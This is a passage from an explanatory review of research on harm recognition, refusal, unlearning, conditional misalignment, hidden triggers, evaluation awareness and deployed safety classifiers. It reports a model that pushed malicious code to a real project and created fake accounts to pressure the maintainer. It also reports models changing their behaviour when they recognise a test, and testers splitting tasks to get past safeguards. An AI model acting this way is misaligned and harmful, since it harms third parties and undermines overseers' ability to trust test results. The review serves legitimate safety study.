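If both models had the same reading of harm, whatever favoured A would count equally against B. The probabilities might then be 0.7 and 0.3, giving a score of zero. A positive score means that each model's reading follows its own decisions. The score was 0.04 at the end of the user's request and 0.23 just before the reply, which supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction in many more models.

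One example of this difference is a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, although it registered as harmful in the reading at the end of the request. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and it registered as harmful only in the reading just before the reply.

Mishra and colleagues then tested whether the harm reading contains information beyond the request's wording. They measured how often a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, a probe at the end of the request scored 81%. A classifier trained on the same examples scored 79% to 81% using a general-purpose numerical summary of the text, without access to the chat model. The probe was clearly better only on harmful requests with a persuasive justification.

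Finally, they compared the readings with the models' own refusals. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and about 5% of the harmless ones. With the threshold set to flag as many harmless prompts as the models refused, Zhao and colleagues' harm-monitoring method caught 23% of the harmful prompts at the end of the request, and the new probe caught about as many as the refusals did. Just before the reply, the earlier method caught 44%, but there it was mostly detecting the decision to refuse. It also outperformed the refusals partly because the researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. In a sample of 135 harmful prompts counted as answered, only 13 had received harmful help.

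These results weaken the view that models usually detect the harm in the harmful requests they answer. If they did, a good probe for harm should catch many of those requests without flagging more harmless requests than the model already refuses. But Mishra and colleagues tested only fairly simple probes at two positions, and a model could encode the information in a form that such probes can't read.

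Other evidence also suggests that disguises sometimes hide the harm from the model. Like Zhao and colleagues, *HARC* (2026) treats harm and refusal as separate directions, but it finds that attacks suppress both before the model begins to answer. *Refusal Is More Than A Single Direction*, a small project by Mann, Caspary and colleagues mainly on Gemma-3 4B, found that disguised requests the model answered scored lower on a harm direction than those it refused. They argue that the model refuses when perceived harm exceeds a threshold and that successful disguises push a request below it. But they measured this score at the end of the input, where readings tend to follow the decision to refuse, so a low score may reflect the decision to answer rather than explain it.

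### Between recognising harm and refusing

If a model can register harm and still answer, refusal must depend on more than registering harm. Li and Harris (2026) studied this in *SafeDepth*, using versions of Llama-3-8B that skip some later layers to save computation. Skipping layers made the model less safe. On one set of disguised requests, the full model gave harmful answers to 8% and a layer-skipping version to 42%.

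Li and Harris trained a probe at every layer. At layer 16, halfway through the model, the probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 95% of the time. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 flagged the prompt but the model still gave a harmful answer. They then switched single later layers on or off while the model read the request. In six cases, skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case, restoring a layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. In another 170 cases, the model kept refusing.

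Those seven cases show that later processing can still determine whether the model refuses after a probe can detect harm. They don't show how often this happens in an intact model, because the layer-skipping versions lacked some of the processing that normally leads to refusal. The 95% figure also has the weakness Wang and colleagues identified, which is that a probe can do well on held-out prompts by relying on their wording.

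Reblitz-Richardson studied which information refusal uses in Olmo-3. A linear probe could distinguish moral from neutral content throughout pretraining, and safety tuning changed the underlying representation only moderately. But the refusal direction came largely from later training. The pretrained model had only a weak precursor of it, with a similarity of 0.155 on a scale where 1 means identical.

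The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request in a pair to the other and measured how much the model's refusal and its moral judgement of the request shifted. Copying one moral direction reproduced 5% of the full effect on judgement, and copying 16 reproduced 66%. For refusal, the share levelled off at about 24%, close to what a single harm direction achieved. Refusal in Olmo-3 therefore seems to use only a small part of the moral information that the model can use for judgement.

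This would explain how a model could call a request wrong if asked, yet still help with it. But 42 pairs is a small sample, and the confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgement includes zero. In Llama-3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so refusal seemed to use moral information broadly. Model families may therefore differ in how far they act on the moral information they register.

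### Refusal features with backups

Experiments that switch a feature off can also underestimate its importance. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for features that cause refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. About two-thirds of the features they identified as critical in each model were inactive on the harmful prompts until the researchers suppressed other features. These features then became active and helped to maintain the refusal. The researchers call this a hydra effect.

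Researchers who suppress one feature and see the model still refuse may therefore conclude too quickly that the feature doesn't matter, as Leiner did when female sticklebacks followed males whose red bellies they couldn't see. Backups may partly explain why turning down the imperative feature in Gemma-2 2B led to so few harmful answers. The harm signal alone may also be strong enough to sustain most refusals.

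Some of the critical features concerned harm or violence, but most were labeled as relating to punctuation and programming. Prakash and colleagues suggest that these features may reflect general grammatical structure, or that the automatic labels are poor. If the labels are right, refusal draws on a good deal of information with no obvious connection to harm.

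## Behaviour that training suppresses without a refusal

Training can also stop a model from using some knowledge, or from behaving badly, without teaching it to refuse. This suppression is harder to study than refusal, because a model that has lost a piece of knowledge and one that merely isn't using it give similar answers on an ordinary test. The difference shows only when something switches the suppression on or off. If a surface cue controls the suppression, a model may behave one way in the contexts evaluators test and another way elsewhere.

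### Making a model forget

*Unlearning* is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, and leave the rest alone. It uses a *forget set* of text on the unwanted topic and a *retain set* of text on other things. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, examine several methods, including a widely used one called RMU. RMU picks a random direction u, multiplies it by a constant c to get a target, and minimises:

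loss = α₁ × (squared distance from the target, on forget text) + α₂ × (squared distance from the original activations, on retain text)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, a word in the forget set produces (5, −2), and the target is (6, 8). The squared distance is 1 + 100 = 101, and training reduces it by moving the activation towards the target. The later layers then receive an activation that has little to do with the text, so the model answers badly. On retain text, any movement away from the original activations adds to the loss.

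The first term doesn't distinguish the words that carry dangerous knowledge from other words. The second term preserves the activations for common words, because they also appear in the retain set, but the topic's own vocabulary mostly doesn't appear there. Training can therefore satisfy both terms by redirecting the activations whenever a topic word appears. Dang and colleagues conclude that this is roughly what happens, and that a single such word can disrupt the answer to a harmless question. For example, a model that has unlearned virology might answer a history question badly because it mentions a virus. They compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on.

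Their mathematical account assumes that a topic word adds small random noise, with variance η, to the model's activations. If the output changes by J for every unit of change in an activation, the error in the output has a standard deviation of J√η. The disruption therefore depends on both the model's sensitivity and the size of the noise. To make the model less sensitive, they add noise to its activations on retain text during training, and they report much better robustness with little change in what the model forgets. The comparison with a backdoor is a little loose, because a backdoor normally produces a particular response, whereas random noise only makes the answers unreliable.

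Dang and colleagues also argue that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. They cite earlier studies in which the knowledge came back after more training on the topic, training on unrelated tasks, or *quantization*, which stores a model's parameters less precisely. Recovery after more training on the topic is the weakest evidence, because the training could have retaught the model some of the material. Quantization couldn't have taught it anything, and training on unrelated tasks is unlikely to have done so.

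All three methods require access to the model's parameters. They show that the model retains the knowledge, but not that a user could reach it by avoiding the topic's vocabulary. The evidence is therefore stronger that topic words trigger the suppression in harmless text than that omitting them prevents it.

### Misconduct that returns in context

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In the best-known example, models were trained to write insecure code without warning the user, and they also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

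One remedy is to mix good examples into the training data, and another is to train on good examples afterwards. A third, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will behave badly only when it gets that instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that all three greatly reduced misconduct on the usual test questions, but that the misconduct returned when the questions resembled the training data.

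In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. None of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The researchers then gave the same questions a marine setting. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, and when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. A fishing trip is no more dangerous a subject than a road trip, so the marine setting works as a shallow cue.

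The format of an answer can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of ordinary questions, and GPT-4.1 to at most 2.1%. When the researchers asked for the answers in a code-like template, the rates were 25% and 43%. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rates with the template were still 22% and 31%.

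Training on good examples *afterwards* worked much better. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time in the code template. That was still about ten times its rate without the template, but a developer might reasonably count the result as a success.

To test inoculation, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its responses when asked its name in the format used for the 90 answers. With inoculation, most versions of the model did so rarely or never. But when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. It also did so fairly often when instructed not to behave that way.

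This looks like a response to wording, because an instruction and its opposite share their words but not their meaning. The response is inconsistent, though. Under one harmless instruction with similar wording, some versions of the model never called themselves Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. When training used a different inoculation instruction, the persona returned only under instructions very close to it.

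Developers mostly train frontier models on the models' own responses, which seems to help. In a separate experiment on false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation instruction 21.6% of the time after training on another model's responses, and 11.6% after training on its own. When it had trained on its own responses, similarly worded harmless instructions no longer produced misaligned answers.

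These results show that a model can behave well on ordinary test questions and still misbehave in a context the test doesn't cover. The researchers put the misconduct into all these models deliberately, so the rates don't indicate how often deployed models misbehave.

### Clean data that creates a trigger

In most of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the bad data alone would have made the model misbehave widely, and adding good data confined the misbehaviour to certain contexts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that even bad data that did almost nothing by itself created a hidden trigger once they added good data.

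In their clearest example, which is harmless, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German, whatever the user's name. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the first user's name, and never with other names. A copy trained on only the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps never answered in German.

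The same thing happened with misconduct, where the bad examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for its task and an inoculation instruction told it to care only about the grade. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| Training data | With the inoculation instruction | With an ordinary instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | within a few points of this |
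| Bad examples only | 6.7% | about the same as untrained |
| 20% bad, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The researchers recorded each training run at its worst point under the inoculation instruction, which probably exaggerates the figures in the first column somewhat. Still, a developer would have found little wrong when testing the bad examples separately, and nothing wrong when testing the final model under an ordinary instruction.

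Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the bad examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so either could be responsible for the trait. Training prefers to credit the task, because the task is a much larger part of each example than a name is. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves only the trigger to take the credit. On a new prompt that contains the trigger, the model should show this fraction of the trait:

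L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m))

Here n is the number of bad examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean ones match the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers use illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples shrinks the last term in the denominator from 30 to 0.015, which raises L to 76%. Adding 100,000 unrelated clean examples instead leaves L at about 3%.

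This fits most of the results. Replacing all the clean number lists with Alpaca's everyday instructions brought the German answers back to zero. But the regression can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German from 50,000 bad examples with no clean data.

The finding complicates the advice to train on closely matched examples, as Xue and colleagues did to reduce false refusals. If all the harmful requests came from one source and shared a template that the matched harmless requests lacked, the model might learn to refuse the template. None of these studies tested that for refusals, but putting both groups in the same forms, as Wu and colleagues did, should avoid the risk.

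### Recognising a test

A model might also behave well because it has noticed that somebody is testing it. The model is then the mimic and the evaluator is the receiver. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ability from the tendency to think about being tested and act on it, which is harder to measure.

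Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, when they showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each was a test. Li and colleagues report that the best model rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random piece of real use 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On transcripts of agents, the figure reached 95%. In Li and colleagues' own newer collection, twelve models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

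Some of this recognition relies on shallow cues. Li and colleagues compared transcripts of real use from different models and found that about 11% of the variation in the scores depended on which model had written the transcript. Every judge rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by removing such cues. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tests that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

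Asking a model whether a transcript is a test doesn't reveal whether it would have considered this unprompted. Models that reason before answering sometimes mention that they may be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning almost never mention it, but they may still recognise tests.

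To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the recognition while keeping the test the same. Several groups have done this by weakening or strengthening the internal directions linked to being tested, and Li and colleagues summarise the results as showing that safety-relevant behaviour also changes. This is evidence that recognition affects behaviour in those models, provided that equally strong steering along other directions has less effect.

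### Replaying an attack

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network, but the institute had left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

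Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could reach the internet. In long tasks like this one, the model relies on summaries of its earlier work. The researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the attack.

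With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every replay. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The model could evidently judge the harm when asked, but that judgement had little influence on what it did during a task. This gap resembles the one between registering harm and refusing, but it appears in a frontier model's behaviour and doesn't depend on a probe.

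The researchers then built 100 other simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
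| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail. An evaluator who looked only at the attack rate would treat the two as equally safe.

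The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but their runs also included much more frequent suspicion that the exercise was a test of their alignment. This suspicion appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Suspicion can also make a model more likely to attack, because nobody seems to be at risk in a simulation. The model would then look worse in a test than it is in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. But it is dangerous for a model to rely on a situation looking simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 treated a real person as simulated, and an adversary could make a real target look like an exercise when the attack would be just as harmful.

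Anthropic found a similar pattern when it examined its own incidents. In one exercise in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic also found that more alignment training made models less prone to interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. This is a reason to think the newer models have really improved, although Anthropic measured this effect with a test too.

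Evidence that the newer models recognise tests doesn't show that their good conduct depends on recognising them. Opus 5.5 may have noticed the test, but it might have declined to attack just as firmly if it hadn't. Comparing Mythos 5 with later models can't settle this, because the later models differ in their training as well as in their awareness. Comparing runs of one model would be better, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The steering experiments show that conduct can depend on recognition, but researchers would have to repeat them on the newer Claude models to find out how much their conduct does.

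### Choosing the models that pass

Tests can favour mimics even if no model reasons about being tested. Developers keep the models that score well, build the next ones from them and drop the rest. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats this as natural selection. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, which measures the good or harm it does, and an alignment signal, which measures how good it looks in a test. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm, even if there is no intention to deceive.

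If both quantities follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ between them, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

deceptive share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The share of beliefs that look good but do harm is 25% when signal and value are unrelated, 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when they agree perfectly. In the simplest simulation, selection raised this share from 25% to about 35% when signal and value were unrelated. By symmetry, it should have raised the share of beliefs that look good and do good just as much, and the average true value stayed close to zero. Selection by an uninformative test lets harmful beliefs through as easily as good ones.

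The more worrying simulations start with a separate cluster of beliefs that look as good as the benign ones but do harm. Eicher reports that when this cluster made up 10% of the starting beliefs, 32% of the final ones were deceptive. The other clusters can also contain beliefs that meet the definition of deceptive, so the starting share was probably above 10% and the real increase may have been smaller. When Eicher let beliefs mutate and selected strongly, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value remained slightly negative.

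Making the evaluator gradually more accurate reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. When Eicher only updated the questions to target common deceptive beliefs, the average true value fell. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by about 9 points and raised the average true value without lowering test scores, similar to how cuckoo hosts did best when they found something new to check.

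The simulation can't show how serious the problem is for real models, because it assumes the correlation between looking good and doing good rather than measuring it. Real training also differs from selecting among random sets of beliefs, since developers can train directly for the conduct they want. If their tests are accurate, selecting models by their results will mostly produce better models. The argument is strongest for conduct that tests measure badly, such as what a model does when it sees no sign of a test.

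## What deployed systems show

Chatbots usually consist of more than a language model. Developers add classifiers that can block requests and standing instructions that users don't see, and they sometimes treat some accounts more strictly than others. Any of these could explain why a chatbot doesn't answer a harmless question. Developers' reports are still the main source of evidence about refusals in frontier models, although developers choose what to publish.

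### Classifiers in front of Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Within days it also replaced the invisible limits on frontier-model development with a classifier of this kind. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. In the API, a flagged request failed unless the developer had switched on this fallback. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

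At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests the classifiers were right to stop, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collected higher figures from outside testers, including the companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI and the organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. A small anonymous study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 harmless exam questions.

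| Tester | Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | users' sessions | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | tasks in ten benchmarks | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | long tasks | about 35% |
| Anonymous study | exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

The rates differ so much mainly because the subject matter differs. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions. Somebody who used Fable to draft contracts might never have triggered the classifiers, while a biology teacher would have triggered them constantly, so an average over all users is a poor guide to what either would experience.

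The fallback made these false alarms much less harmful. On a set of graduate-level science questions run by Vals AI, Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8 could answer the flagged questions and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions in Fable's place. If a false alarm does little harm, the threshold rule favours a stricter classifier, so frequent fallbacks are partly the expected result of a sensible design.

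In the anonymous study, the classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on chemistry and 8 of 15 on medicine. They blocked none of the 60 questions on maths, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. The computer security questions presumably passed because they tested textbook knowledge and didn't ask for practical help. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The study emphasises that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but with so few questions, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The individual questions are more informative. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, so the classifier was apparently responding to the subject, not to any sign of danger.

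Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", so the blocking of the giraffe question doesn't mean that training accidentally taught the classifier a bad cue. Subject matter is also harder for an adversary to remove than an alarming word. Someone who wants help growing a pathogen can change the tone of the request and invent a respectable purpose, but is still asking about biology. A classifier that blocks a whole subject and one that blocks certain words may both stop the giraffe question, but only the word-based one is easy to evade.

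### What Anthropic changed in August

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that it had retuned the biology classifier, cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic trains the classifier on data produced from written rules about what to block and allow, which it calls a constitution. It rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

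Users should now get far more answers from Fable itself about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and healthcare professionals should get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by August was Opus 5. Some requests that are very probably harmless also go to the weaker model because they fall within a deliberate safety margin.

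The drop could come from a more lenient threshold or from better accuracy, and Anthropic describes the change in both ways. Its diagram shows a boundary moving to let more requests through, but it also writes that the classifier has become better at telling harmless queries from *dual-use* ones, which could serve good or harmful ends. Rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier could well have improved its accuracy. But when Xue and colleagues trained models on harmless examples that closely matched the harmful ones, the models missed more harmful requests as they refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report how often the classifier missed harm before or after the change. The 85% figure therefore shows that Anthropic could avoid most of the fallbacks, but not how much protection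 it gave up.

Developers sometimes choose a rough cue on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model may look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Anthropic accepts that this rule will block some harmless searches. The cue is harder to fake than a polite tone or a professional title because rewording a request doesn't give an attacker the source code. But it does little to protect open-source software, whose code anyone can download.

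### Refusal rates from version to version

The same system card compares several Claude models' responses to single requests across 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy and seven languages. "Model alone" means without standing instructions, and "in the app" means with the instructions Anthropic gives the model on its website. Fable's extra classifiers were off in both cases.

| Model | Missed harm, model alone | Missed harm, in the app | False refusals, model alone | False refusals, in the app |
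|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The app's instructions reduced missed harm in all four models but increased false refusals. The tradeoff was still favorable. In Fable 5.1, missed harm fell by almost 5 percentage points, while false refusals rose by only a third of a point.

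In the app, Fable 5.1 made fewer errors of both kinds than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. A difference in caution can't explain that, so Fable 5.1 was probably better at telling these harmful requests from the harmless ones. Without the app's instructions, most of the gap in missed harm between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to decline the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. In one case it refused to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Some health workers would approve of that answer, and Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative.

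Anthropic also tested the models as coding agents on 61 malicious security requests and 61 permitted ones, running each request ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of the malicious requests and helped with 96.9% of the permitted ones, while Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. Sonnet was more cautious than Opus, much as it had been more cautious than its predecessor. But Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet and helped with 99.0% of the permitted ones. Mythos helped in only about 13 more of the 610 permitted runs than Sonnet, so the difference may come from one or two prompts.

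Refusal rates also varied with the task, which a single overall rate for each model would hide. When the models controlled a computer's screen and command line, Opus 5 refused 94% of harmful tasks and Sonnet 5 refused 85%, but Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious coding requests.

It would also hide the effect of the classifiers. Without the classifiers, Fable 5 wrongly refused 0.01% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's table. Yet in June they blocked every high-school biology question in the anonymous study. Both figures can be correct, because the first covers only part of what users encountered. Anthropic also revises its tests between releases, so figures from different system cards may not be comparable.

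Still, Anthropic publishes results that make its newest model look worse. Its policy experts found Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed that Opus 5 was similarly susceptible to fictional and role-play framings.

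A stated academic purpose is evidence of what a user wants, so it may be reasonable for it to affect the answer somewhat. But anyone can claim such a purpose, and extremist propaganda can be used the same way whatever reason the user gave for requesting it. These observations suggest that refusals in a frontier model still depend partly on shallow cues. However, the observations come from experts reading transcripts, and Anthropic does not report how large the effect is.

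### Stricter boundaries for some users

OpenAI became stricter about cybersecurity over the summer of 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. "Potentially harmful" may include a lot of ordinary security work, so the figure doesn't show that the new safeguards make fewer mistakes. If OpenAI applied the same definition to similar traffic, the earlier safeguards stopped at most about a tenth of the activity it considers potentially harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

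GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can also apply different boundaries to different people. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained the model to do this. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of risky security requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

The worked example of a model that judges requests by their wording shows why this can help. When 1% of requests were harmful, the model at its best threshold missed 26% of them and refused 9% of harmless ones. Suppose that 10% of the requests from flagged accounts are harmful. The best threshold for those accounts drops from 1.34 to about 0.14, where the model misses only 3% of harmful requests but refuses 44% of harmless ones. Everyone else keeps the old threshold. The benefit depends on how accurately the developer flags accounts, because people flagged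 by mistake also have 44% of their harmless requests refused. An adversary can also try to avoid being flagged by opening a new account or behaving innocently for a while.

OpenAI applies stricter limits, for example on sexual content and dangerous challenges, to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. These limits reflect the greater harm an answer might do to a young user, not greater suspicion of bad intent.

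Astra also seems to have improved in ways that a stricter boundary can't explain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of disguised cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI notes that the prompts in one of its disguise tests were designed to get past earlier models. If the cybersecurity set was similar, the comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage. Half the prompts in that test did come from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not simply have learned that attacker's disguises.

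### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's shift since GPT-5 towards judging the output relies on a method that Yuan and colleagues call *safe completions*. The training penalises answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewards safe answers according to how helpful they are. A simple way to combine the two would be:

reward = helpfulness × safety

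Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and a user asks a dual-use chemistry question. A complete recipe for something dangerous might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model then learns to give the general explanation, whether the user is a student or a criminal.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with the older refusal training in controlled experiments and in production models. They found that safe completions made the models more helpful and safer, especially on dual-use requests, and made the remaining failures less severe. The controlled experiments are better evidence about the method, because successive production models differ in many other ways.

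The harmful content of an answer is probably harder to disguise than the wording of a request. An adversary can remove alarming words or invent an innocent purpose, but the answer is useless to them unless it contains the dangerous details. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel in which somebody makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel.

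Judging answers doesn't remove the problem of dual use. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. An answer that helps with such work could also help a poisoner, so a developer still has to decide how much detail to allow and for whom. The system that grades answers during training can also learn shallow cues, as the guard models did when they treated refusal wording as a sign of harmlessness.

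An adversary may also split a harmful task into parts that are harmless on their own. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to get working attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated this aim. In ten sessions, the testers split the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, each time with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well without Fable's help. Even so, a grader that checked Fable's answers one at a time would have found little to flag. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 therefore also look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

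## How an evaluator can test for dependence on shallow cues

Anyone who can send requests to a chatbot can run a basic test of whether its refusals depend on a shallow cue, without access to the model's internals or training data. The test requires requests in which harmfulness and the cue vary independently, and a way of scoring the answers that doesn't itself rely on a shallow cue.

### Crossing harm with the cue

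Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model refuses requests because they contain words for crimes, such as "steal". The evaluator writes 200 sets of four requests. Each set has a harmful request with a crime word, a harmful request without one, a harmless request with one, and a harmless request without one. The table shows one set, with invented refusal rates across all 200 sets.

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
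|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "How can I steal my neighbour's bicycle?" 98% | "How can I take my neighbour's bicycle without permission?" 40% |
| Harmless | "How can I stop people stealing my bicycle?" 30% | "How can I lock my bicycle safely?" 2% |

The effects, in percentage points, are:

average effect of harm = ½ × [(98 − 30) + (40 − 2)] = 53

average effect of the cue = ½ × [(98 − 40) + (30 − 2)] = 43

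interaction = (98 − 40) − (30 − 2) = 30

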